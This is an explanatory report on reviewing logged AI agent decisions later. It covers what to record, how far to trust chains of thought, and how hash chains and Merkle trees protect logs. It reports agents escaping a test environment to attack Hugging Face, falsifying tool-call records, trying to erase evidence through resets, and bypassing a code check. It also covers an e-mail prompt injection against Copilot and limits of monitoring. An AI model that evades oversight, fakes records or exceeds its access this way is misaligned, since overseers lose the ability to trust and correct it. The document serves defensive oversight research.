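# Reviewing logged AI decisions later, with more capable overseers

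## The idea of reviewing AI decisions after the fact

Overseeing an AI system means judging whether its answers were right, its code was safe, and its actions were what its developer or user would have wanted. Sometimes nobody available can judge this. One response is to record what the system did and review the record later, when people know how things turned out or have better ways to interpret it.

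Narrow expertise is one form of the difficulty. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the premise that even the best human experts know only one area well, so none of them can confirm a superhuman answer that spans several. A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing the right diagnosis.

It is worse when people do reach a judgment and get it wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors of judgment. One of its examples is the luminiferous aether, a medium that light supposedly traveled through. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the idea, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and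 Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to give it up. By 1920 even a mediocre referee could easily have caught a mistake that a careful one had little chance of catching in 1880.

Bowkis and colleagues think most fields correct their mistakes through later review, though less well where hypotheses are hard to test. They doubt this will be enough for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, because an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. The case for later review is therefore strong in general but weakest where a mistake would do the most harm.

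### Terms

*Later review* means examining a recorded AI decision after it has taken effect, with more knowledge or better tools than anyone had at the time. The time between the decision and its review is the *review lag*. An *overseer* is a person, an institution or a second AI model that judges an AI system's behavior.

Much of the evidence concerns *agents*, AI models that act through software tools over many steps. A *tool call* is an agent's request to run a command or use a program, along with the result it gets back. A *transcript* is the step-by-step record of one run, including its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. The reasoning in a transcript, which the model writes out before it acts or answers, is called the *chain of thought*.

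*Live monitoring* means checking an AI system's actions as they happen, with the chance to stop them. Some researchers think agents need this above all. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that oversight has to take place during the run because agents make damaging or irreversible errors, reviewers who look only at outputs miss many of them, and no amount of testing beforehand can cover everything a flexible agent might do. Later review can't prevent harm that is immediate and permanent, but it offers a second look at decisions that a live monitor let through because nobody could yet see anything wrong with them.

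A later reviewer examines the decision itself and treats the outcome, if there is one, as evidence. Waiting for outcomes is not enough, because a bad outcome shows that something went wrong but often not which step was at fault, and a bad decision can turn out well by luck or do damage that nobody notices.

The line between live monitoring and later review is not always sharp. OpenAI has a model read the sessions of its internal coding agents after they end and pass suspicious ones to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). This is not live monitoring, because it happens too late to block the action. But a reviewer using current tools just after the session knows little more than a monitor could have known during it, so such a system is better described as delayed monitoring.

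### What a later overseer can know

A later overseer may know how the decision turned out, have better tools for reading the record, or have a stronger model to read it.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had AI agents handle refunds, recalls and damage reports in a simulated office for an imaginary online retailer, and collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed. In the after-the-fact condition, a second model read the whole run, knowing that it had failed but not why, then picked one step and proposed a different action. The researchers restored the office to its state just before that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent carry on, repeating this five times. The score was the agent's success rate with the new action minus its success rate when the researchers replayed the original action.

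In the live condition, the second model watched the run without knowing how it would end and could step in once, just before an irreversible action such as a refund or an e-mail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best of the 13 models at explaining failures afterwards, but it was the weakest of the five that Canale and Soulis tried as live supervisors. It scored 14.5 points lower live than afterwards on the same runs. Hindsight is probably part of the reason, but not all of it, because the live supervisor could act only at certain steps, was penalized for interrupting, and had to leave successful runs alone. The result does show that a model's skill at explaining failures afterwards is a poor guide to its skill at live supervision.

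Better tools help reviewers even when the outcome is already known. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a hacking test on which models had scored unexpectedly low. The researchers suspected that the models were refusing the task, so they scanned the transcripts for refusals. When they read the results by hand, they found that the scan had missed some. Models phrased their refusals differently, especially across generations, and some clear refusals contained none of the obvious keywords. Finding the missed refusals in the same transcripts took a more sophisticated search.

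*CARE* (2026) describes a commercial use of a stronger model to review a weaker one. A company answers customers with its own in-house model, and an outside frontier model, one of the most capable available, inspects the conversations afterwards. One step analyzes the conversation, and an independent reviewer then challenges the analysis against the company's policies and returns a verdict of bad, expected or inconclusive. Cases that the reviewer cannot confirm are marked inconclusive or sent to a person, never passed. The outside model already existed when the conversations took place, but there may be no stronger model to review a frontier system, so its overseers would have to wait for one.

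### What hindsight does not settle

Reviewing a decision later still requires judgment. When an agent fails over dozens of steps, researchers often ask annotators to mark the decisive one, but Canale and Soulis point out that a different choice may be just as valid. They cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always blaming the last step matches the label 67–96% of the time on existing tests, which suggests that agreement with labels proves little. Their own replay method avoids labels, but it shows only that changing a given step would have rescued the run, and that step may not be where the trouble began. Repairing failures was also difficult with hindsight. The highest-scoring model raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 points, and five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

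Questions about a model's motives are even harder to answer. *Model forensics* is the investigation of why a model took a particular action, and whether the action was a mistake or knowing misconduct. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* identifies the central problem as one of inference, because many different motives fit the same behavior. *Model Incrimination* acknowledges that investigators have no ground truth about why a model acted, and uses agreement among several independent experiments as its standard of evidence. More time and better methods can make a conclusion about motive more probable, but reviewers would still have no known answer to check it against.

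Other questions never get easier as reviewers improve, because the log lacks the facts that would settle them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that points to the current state of a code repository, where a project keeps its files. By the time anyone reviews the log, the files have changed. A log entry that reads "selected tool A" also leaves out the alternatives and evidence the agent had. A reviewer can ask a model to explain the choice afterwards, but the explanation is new and cannot replace the missing record.

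### Where the proposals come from

Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that is about to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Magma has between six months and two years to take precautions before a rival is likely to deploy something similar. One of its aims is to keep its supervision "competitive" with its AI systems, so that they rarely or never deceive their supervisors. This mostly concerns oversight at the time the systems act. Magma should break tasks into parts that people can check, set AI systems to examine one another, and avoid having an untrusted system far more powerful than the ones Magma understands.

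Karnofsky discusses later examination in a different part of the essay, on testing. He suggests intense, randomized audits, in which the company spends 100 times the usual effort examining work that its normal process has approved, such as a piece of AI-written code. One way to do this, he adds, would be to use newly available AI assistance to re-examine episodes from early in training. This is the idea of later review, but he gives it only one sentence and applies it to training rather than to decisions made in deployment.

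He also gives a reason to keep some tools out of training. If a developer uses a method of reading a model's internal state during training, and penalizes states that look dishonest, the model may learn to disguise them. If the developer saves the method for testing, training won't have taught the model to evade it, and the method will probably reveal whatever problems exist. When an audit finds a problem, Karnofsky thinks the company should conclude that its methods are failing and warn others, rather than just penalize that one behavior and move on.

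Joe Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025) is partly about how to make cooperation attractive to an AI that might otherwise try to escape human control. A developer who wants to reward cooperation has to know which systems are cooperating, and some may only appear to be. Carlsmith suggests that developers might credibly commit to working out later which AIs had cooperated and which had been adversarial, and to rewarding the cooperators. They might also save copies of their systems and examine their motives with methods developed later. Unlike Karnofsky's audits, which test the developer's own methods, this review is meant to establish how particular systems behaved, and Carlsmith wants those systems to expect it.

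*On model weight preservation* reports that in November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those in significant internal use, for at least the lifetime of the company. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Investigators can use them for *resampling*, which means running the old model again from a chosen point in an old transcript, often with the text altered, to see what changes its behavior. Preserving the weights does not preserve the files, websites and other systems that the model was dealing with when it acted.

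### Two episodes from 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models try to break into simulated networks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic identified all three incidents on July 24, roughly three months after the earliest, which occurred in April.

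OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises between July 29 and August 16. They concentrated on events from July 7 to July 13. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

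### What the scheme needs

Later review depends on four conditions, and the failure of any one can defeat it.

Reviewing a decision later requires a sufficient record of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls for all the inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, such as filters, so that investigators can see what each part contributed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that reproducing an incident requires at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system. Even those may not be enough if the model was interacting with live outside services.

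The record also has to be intact. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though on a small scale.

The reviewer also has to be capable and honest. Capability includes *recall*, the share of true cases that a search finds. Honesty becomes a problem when the reviewer is an AI. A *trusted model* is one that overseers have reason to believe will review honestly, and weak models are easier to trust than strong ones. Carlsmith lists humans and very weak systems such as GPT-4 as typical trusted reviewers. He lists another copy of the system under review as a typical untrusted one, because the two might collude. Overseers may therefore have the least reason to believe the models that are best able to follow a difficult record.

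Finally, later review can only help if there is still a way to fix the problem once it is found. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that needs a thousand bad actions to copy itself out of its developer's control. Checking one action in a thousand would have a good chance of catching it. But if the AI performs all thousand quickly and the checks come afterwards, it may have escaped before anyone responds.

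## What to record

How much a developer should record depends on what a later reviewer will want to do. A reviewer needs far less recorded data to read about a decision than to run the agent again with one sentence of its instructions changed.

AI systems produce logs, chains of thought and activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that these make AI work easier to audit than the same work done by people. But much of this material disappears unless someone decides to keep it. For example, computers normally discard activations soon after using them.

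| What the reviewer wants to do | What the developer has to have kept |
|---|---|
| Read what happened | Every input, chain of thought, tool call and result, in order and with times |
| Replay the run | The transcript, file snapshots, software versions and the state of outside services |
| Question the model | The transcript, the exact model version and a way to run it |
| Change the context and rerun | The exact inputs, the weights, the settings and a working copy of the environment |
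| Inspect internal activity | The exact inputs and the weights, or the activations themselves |

### Reading the transcript

A transcript can look complete and still lack text that the user never saw, such as the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes how a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it in May 2025 to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A reviewer who had only the users' questions and Grok's answers could not have found the cause.

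Another of its cases is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. An attacker could send an e-mail with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. The public accounts describe the attack but don't establish whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for its user's or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would want the e-mail as Copilot received it, the prompts passed between its components, and the chain of thought.

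*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the information that investigators need into three categories:

- **Activity logs** cover prompts, outside material such as web pages, chains of thought and actions, along with times and identifiers, for every model and every piece of surrounding software.
- **System documentation and access** covers the model version, its settings and a history of changes. In serious cases it extends to access to the model itself.
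- **Tool information** covers the agent's tools, their versions and permissions, the errors they returned, and their state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

Developers may overlook the tool information because some of it never passes through the model. If an agent works in a web browser, for example, its log may consist of screenshots, which won't show that the user agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Errors are also worth recording. A customer-service agent may give generic advice because a limit on requests blocked it from looking up the customer's orders, and a reviewer who can't see that error might conclude that the agent never tried to look them up.

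### Replaying the run

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats the message history and file-system snapshots as the minimum to record. The message history shows what the agent had read and done so far, and the snapshots let its next command run on the files as they were at the time. A single snapshot from the start of the run may not be enough. If an agent deletes a file at step 40, a reviewer who wants to restart the agent at step 41 needs the files as they were then. Otherwise, the reviewer has to repeat the first 40 steps, which may not produce the same result.

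Runs that used live outside services are harder to replay, because the log has results only for the requests the agent actually made. Suppose an agent searched an online shop and bought something. A reviewer can give the model the saved search results again and see whether it chooses the same item. But if the agent searches for something different the second time, the log has no results for that search. The live shop will return today's prices and stock, and letting the agent continue might place a real order.

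*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that a language model could simulate the missing results. That would keep the run going, but the simulation may differ from the real service in the detail that mattered, and the agent may notice that something is wrong and behave differently. Canale and Soulis could restore their imaginary retailer to any earlier step because the whole office was simulated. Developers can build their own test environments that way, but they can't restore the web to an earlier state.

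### Questioning the model and changing its context

The remaining methods require the model itself, and a product name is not enough to identify it. On April 25, 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering but did not change its name. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore recommends recording the exact version and a log of changes. It also recommends recording runtime settings such as the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the *seed*, the number from which the computer generates that randomness.

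Questioning the model takes the least preparation. The reviewer loads the old transcript, asks the model what it was doing, and treats the answer only as a lead to check.

Changing the context requires recording more. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers asked Kimi to add an automatic check for a common coding error to a software library, and then save its change to the project's history. The check blocked the save because the library already contained many of these errors. In 13% of runs, Kimi bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors.

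To learn why, the researchers varied the number of errors, asked Kimi in the third person what ought to be done, and let it choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. The saved conversation and the model would have been enough for the third-person question. To vary the number of errors, they also needed an editable copy of the library and a place to run it. The copy has to be close to the original, because otherwise an accidental difference, rather than the edit, might change the model's behavior.

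### Storing text, weights and activations

Text takes up little space. As an illustration, suppose a developer keeps 481 million transcripts of 100,000 *tokens* each. A token is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit, and a computer can store it as a number in 4 bytes:

481,000,000 × 100,000 × 4 bytes ≈ 190 terabytes

The text would fit on ten 20-terabyte hard drives. File snapshots could easily take more room, since one megabyte of changed files per transcript would add 481 terabytes.

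Activations take up far more space than text. Suppose, again for illustration, that the model has 100 layers and each layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token. That makes 2 megabytes per token and 200 gigabytes per transcript. Storing the activations for all 481 million transcripts would take about 96 million terabytes, half a million times as much as the text.

Keeping the weights takes much less storage than keeping the activations. A model with a trillion weights of 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, the same as the activations from ten transcripts, and one copy serves every transcript the model produced. A reviewer who finds a suspicious transcript can run its saved text through the model and recompute the activations for that transcript alone. This usually takes less time than the original run, because the model can process many tokens of a finished text at once but has to write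 new text one token at a time. The developer also has to keep software and hardware that can still run the model, which becomes harder as the review lag grows.

The recomputed numbers may not match the originals exactly, because computers round. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Models add up long lists of numbers, and the order of addition can depend on the chip, the software version and how many other requests the chip was handling.

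These differences are usually small when the text is fixed. They matter more when the model generates the text again, because a tiny change can determine which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice. Even using the original seed doesn't guarantee the original output. A reviewer who reruns a decision should do it many times and look at how often each outcome occurs.

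Incomplete records can cause bigger errors than rounding. The software around an agent often shortens or summarizes a long conversation to fit the model's limits, so by step 300 the model may not have been working from the full conversation. A developer may also have run a compressed version of the weights to save money, and the same text can sometimes break into tokens in more than one way. The safest log records the exact sequence of tokens the model received in each call and identifies the exact weights that processed it.

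### What was missing in the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI gave the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. These records were better than most reviewers can expect, but gaps in them still limited what the investigators could establish.

The most serious gap was the lack of access to the main model involved. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident and restricted research access, so neither the investigators nor OpenAI's own researchers could run it. They did have GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5% or so, but nobody could take an HPIM agent back to the moment it found the message board,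 remove a message and see whether it still joined the attack.

Many of the agents wanted to doctor the tool calls in their transcripts because they believed that an automated scorer would read them, yet they seemed unconcerned that the same scorer might read their chains of thought. The investigation left open why. METR suggests that this might come from OpenAI's policy of trying not to train on chains of thought, from a paper about the test that the agents had read, or from background knowledge. Rerunning the agents without the paper could have helped narrow this down. Encrypting a dangerous model is a reasonable precaution, but investigators also need a secure way to run it.

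The transcripts also recorded only approximate start and end times for each run, not times for individual actions, which made it hard to put the actions of different agents in order. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available.

The investigators built a substitute by finding moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and estimating the times in between from the number of steps. They tested this by hiding known times and estimating each one from its neighbors. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes, but the worst error was about nine hours. The known times also tend to cluster, so the tests mostly covered stretches where estimating was easy.

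The investigators' estimated times were good enough for a general timeline but not for every question about who did something first. At least three agents appear to have faked tool results before the agent whose method later spread across the message board. The investigators don't know why the earlier methods didn't spread, and one explanation they consider is that the estimated times are wrong.

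Most of the transcripts were also missing some activity. Some ended too early, and others lost recent steps when the *container*, the isolated computing environment in which an agent worked, was reset. To measure the loss, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 and the likely agent, but not the action, for six more. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could make this estimate only because the board was a separate record they could check the transcripts against. An earlier version of the test had shown that about 285 transcripts selected by keyword held only about 30% of the activity, and OpenAI then supplied a fuller set.

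Even a small gap in the logs can matter if it removes important evidence. Some agents wanted to trigger a reset to erase evidence that they had seen a forbidden answer. A successful attempt might have erased its own traces, so the investigators could not rule one out from the transcripts alone. They think a successful attempt is unlikely because the agents had discussed resets at length on the board and had repeatedly failed to cause them. Some transcripts were also missing their endings, where an agent submits its work. The investigators think this partly explains why their searches found less than they expected about how agents finally submitted.

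Investigators need records from before an incident to answer some questions about it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether misbehavior can be traced to particular runs of reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding some of its behavior. To make that possible, the developer would have to keep the training tasks and rewards, and probably copies of the model from different stages of training.

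### How far to trust the recorded reasoning

The chain of thought is often the most useful part of a transcript. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring it can be far more effective at catching misbehavior than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Investigators also get their ideas about what happened from the chain of thought. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even with a tool that could perfectly answer any yes-or-no question about a model's reasoning, investigators would still need readable reasoning to know which questions to ask.

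There is good reason to think that some of a model's written reasoning helps it reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that today's models can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a hard enough problem they have to write down intermediate steps and build on them. The argument is weaker for easy tasks, and for models that explain their steps only because a user asked them to, since the model may not need the text to reach its answer. A later reviewer therefore has a better chance of finding the reasoning behind a long, complicated scheme than behind a simple bad choice. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cautions, citing Turpin and colleagues (2023), that written reasoning is not always faithful to the process that produced the answer.

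A model might also write its reasoning to suit whoever will read it, though models so far seem to be bad at this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats the limitation as reassuring. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that models penalized in training for thinking about cheating can learn to hide it. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", all else being equal. It also recommends that developers test how well their models' reasoning can be monitored and publish the results. The archive should include those results with the transcripts, along with a note of any training on the chain of thought, so that a reviewer years later can judge how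 far to trust that model version's reasoning.

Honest reasoning can still be hard to follow. The Hugging Face agents wrote in short fragments full of private names and abbreviations. The investigators found these hard to interpret without a lot of context, and were still unsure what the agent meant in some passages.

### If the reasoning becomes unreadable

Written reasoning may not remain available to record. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review. It concludes that the conditions current oversight depends on are likely to erode unless developers intervene.

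The clearest threat to later review is *latent reasoning*, in which a model does all its thinking in its internal state rather than in writing. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, notes that one of the strongest sources of oversight would disappear if models that reason this way replaced today's. The experts disagreed about whether this will happen.

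A log from a latent-reasoning model would still show its inputs, tool calls and outputs. According to Taylor's summary, watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. An agent copying its own weights to an outside server would probably be an obvious case. But if an agent deleted a monitoring script while tidying up a project, its intent might be unclear, and the reviewer would have no written reasoning to help tell a mistake from sabotage.

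Saved weights are a partial substitute, because a reviewer could recompute the model's internal states and examine them with whatever tools exist by then. This is a reason to keep the weights of models that nobody can yet interpret, though the research needed to interpret them may not succeed. Taylor and colleagues think methods for reading a model's internals are promising but not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

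Changes in how AI systems store memories could also make record-keeping harder. Current systems store their memories and send messages to other systems as text. Future ones might store memories as lists of numbers that people can't read, or keep updating their weights between sessions. If the weights kept changing, one saved copy per release would no longer match every transcript. The developer would need to save a copy for each session or a record of every update. At 2 terabytes a copy, the weights would soon take up far more space than the text.

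UK AISI says some of this loss could go unnoticed because many of the properties that oversight depends on are not routinely tracked. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers measure these properties, keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and maintain logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behavior. In Taylor's personal view, logging and reproducibility are among the neglected areas of oversight research.

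## Protecting records from alteration

A log that is complete when an agent finishes its work can be wrong by the time anyone reviews it. A longer delay before review allows more time for faults and tampering, and the *operator*, the organization that runs the agent, may have a motive to alter a log that would embarrass it. Other logs are wrong from the start. It helps to separate four failures, because a method that exposes one may miss another.

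| Failure | Who or what could cause it | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes an entry later | The operator, an intruder, an AI that can reach the log, or a storage fault | Linked hashes, with a recent one held elsewhere |
| Someone deletes an entry | The operator, an intruder, an AI that can reach the log, or a botched move to new storage | Linked hashes, with a recent one held elsewhere |
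| Nobody writes the entry | An AI that acts by an unlogged route, an operator or intruder that turns logging off, or a software bug | A separate record of the same events |
| The entry is false when written | An AI that fakes a tool result, an operator or intruder that alters the logging software, or a software bug | A separate record of the same events |

Since the 1990s, cryptographers have had good methods for exposing later changes to records and deletions from them. Entries that were never recorded, or were false when recorded, are much harder to deal with, and cryptography alone can't expose them.

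### Hashes and hash chains

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with the example of a laboratory notebook. Its pages are numbered and sewn in, so it is hard to add or remove one without leaving traces, whereas someone can change a computer file without leaving any.

One remedy is to leave a copy of the file with an outside party. Haber and Stornetta call this a "digital safety-deposit box" and note that the outsider can read the file, has to store all of it, and might lose it. Sending a *hash* instead avoids most of these problems. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same number. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes whether its input is one word or a transcript of a million tokens. Changing one comma in the transcript produces a completely different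 hash.

Storing a hash beside each entry does little good, because whoever changes the entry can compute a new hash to match. A *hash chain* makes this harder by computing each hash from the new entry and the previous hash together:

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Suppose an agent's log has three entries. The hashes in this example are invented and only four characters long.

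| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opened the customer file | 4a1c | 4a1c |
| 2 | Agent e-mailed the file to an outside address | 9be2 | e630 |
| 3 | Agent closed the file | 07d5 | 51f8 |

A forger later rewrites entry 2 as "Agent e-mailed the file to its owner". If the forger leaves the old hash in place, a reviewer who recomputes it gets e630 instead of 9be2. If the forger replaces that hash too, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash, 07d5, was computed using 9be2, and recomputing it with e630 gives 51f8. If the forger also replaces the third hash, all three entries agree, and a reviewer who has only the log can't detect the change. But anyone who wrote down 07d5 before the forgery can detect it, because the log now ends in 51f8.

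Protecting the whole log therefore requires keeping only one short number where the forger can't change it. Without that number, even a clumsy forger can alter the end of the log undetected, because no later entry depends on the last one. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 agent events at ten positions. The chain alone caught edits and deletions at every position except the final event.

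### Putting the latest hash out of reach

Haber and Stornetta wanted a time-stamping service that couldn't falsify a time-stamp. A client sends the service a hash. The service adds the time, a serial number and details from the previous client's certificate, then signs the result with a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can make this signature, but anyone can check it. The service later sends the client the identity of the next client.

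To back-date a document, the service would have to insert the document's hash into certificates that other clients already hold. A challenger can ask those clients to show their certificates. The service could then cheat only by fabricating a chain of certificates longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

Haber and Stornetta note that a time-stamp is evidence only that a document was not back-dated. If an operator edits a log on Monday and gets it stamped on Tuesday, the stamp is valid for the edited version. Agent logs therefore need frequent stamps. If a log records one event per second and is stamped every 100 events, an entry can go up to 100 seconds without outside protection.

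Outside hashes also expose an operator that shows different people different versions of a log, each of which can have a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues forked their log in this way at ten points. Checking the chain revealed none of the forks, but comparing the forked logs with hashes the researchers had already published revealed all ten.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect existing log entries if an attacker captures the machine that keeps the log. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. It authenticates each entry with the current key, then replaces that key with a hash of it and erases the old one. The attacker finds only the current key and can't work backward to the earlier ones, so the trusted machine can detect any change to the earlier entries.

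An AI agent that took over the machine holding its own log would face the same limit. It could write anything from then on, but it couldn't change earlier entries without being detected.

### Proving that one transcript belongs to a log

Hash chains are slow to check because a reviewer has to work through everything recorded after an old entry to confirm that it belongs to the log. A *Merkle tree* shortens this check by combining hashes in pairs.

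An operator with four transcripts, A, B, C and D, hashes each one, then hashes the hashes of A and B together, and does the same for C and D. The operator then hashes those two results together and publishes the final hash, called the *root*. To prove later that C was in the log, the operator hands over C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The reviewer hashes C, hashes the result together with the hash of D, hashes that together with the combined hash of A and B, and checks that the final result matches the published root.

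The proof for four transcripts needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet. A Merkle tree over that many would have 29 levels above the transcripts' own hashes:

2²⁸ = 268,435,456 < 481,000,000 < 2²⁹ = 536,870,912

A proof for any one transcript would take about 29 hashes, or 928 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. With a hash chain, the average proof would take about 240 million hashes.

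*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents such a system and tests it on 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 3 kilobytes of data, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The paper also shows how to prove efficiently that today's root extends last month's root without replacing any of the history. A reviewer who kept last month's root can demand this proof without receiving the whole log.

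Crosby and Wallach stress that if the party keeping the log knows nobody will check a particular root, it can tamper freely with the entries under that root. Their scheme needs at least one honest auditor, and the auditors have to compare the roots they receive.

An outside investigator can later check a handful of transcripts against a root published months earlier without seeing the rest. But this doesn't show that the operator handed over all the relevant ones. Crosby and Wallach offer a partial solution, in which the system marks certain entries when it writes them and each branch of the tree records whether it contains a marked entry. The operator can then prove that it has handed over every marked entry. For example, a developer could mark every transcript in which an agent used the internet. However, the developer would have to decide in advance what to mark, and a transcript would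 go unmarked if the agent got online undetected.

### What a valid log can leave out

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that signing and hashing by the party under review can't show that its log is complete. They compare two possible histories. In one, an agent sends three e-mails with a person's approval and logs all three. In the other, it also sends a fourth without approval and doesn't log it. The signed entries, the hash chain and any hash held by an outsider are the same in both histories. A reviewer who has only those records can't tell which history took place, and so can't conclude that every e-mail had approval.

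Showing that the agent broke the rule can be much easier. It takes one authenticated e-mail and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include that e-mail.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same limit on real software. An agent's *harness* is the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, and it usually writes the record too. The researchers added a hash chain to the harness of a coding tool called aider, then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced, but the hash chain verified in all 28.

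Records can also be incomplete without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects any reply that contains more than one tool call and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that this fault and a similar one had removed tool calls from the records of 19 of 28 runs, though all 19 records looked orderly. The fault was mostly confined to SWE-agent. Across five harnesses, the researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader.

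In the Hugging Face incident, the agents themselves wrote some of the false records, hoping to deceive an automated scorer. METR found clear evidence of falsified tool-call records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious tests. They also looked for subtler falsification and for past entries that agents had deleted or edited. They found neither, but couldn't rule either out. A hash chain over these transcripts would still have verified, because the records were already false before they could be hashed.

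Careful reading is not a reliable substitute for protecting records from alteration. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, then had AI models and people judge whether altered and original copies were genuine. They kept the changes subtle enough that a strong model couldn't pick out the altered copy even with the original beside it. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the genuine ones. The human panel, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the genuine ones.

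### Keeping a second record

A log is safer where the AI can't reach it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents could edit or delete logs inside their own containers, and some tried to remove evidence that way, but METR confirms that those logs were not the authoritative ones. Storing the log elsewhere protects what is already in it, but doesn't correct a tool result that was false before it was logged.

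A second system that observes the same events can expose this. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger at the two points every harness must go through, where it calls the model and where it acts on its surroundings. They then compared the ledger with the harness's record to find events missing from the record and entries that had been fabricated. On runs with GPT-5.5, for which they had fixed every rule in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. On another set of records, in five formats, it caught 109 of 115 alterations.

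The mechanical comparison did far better than any reader. But the researchers altered only the harness's record, not the ledger, so the method still depends on keeping the agent away from the ledger.

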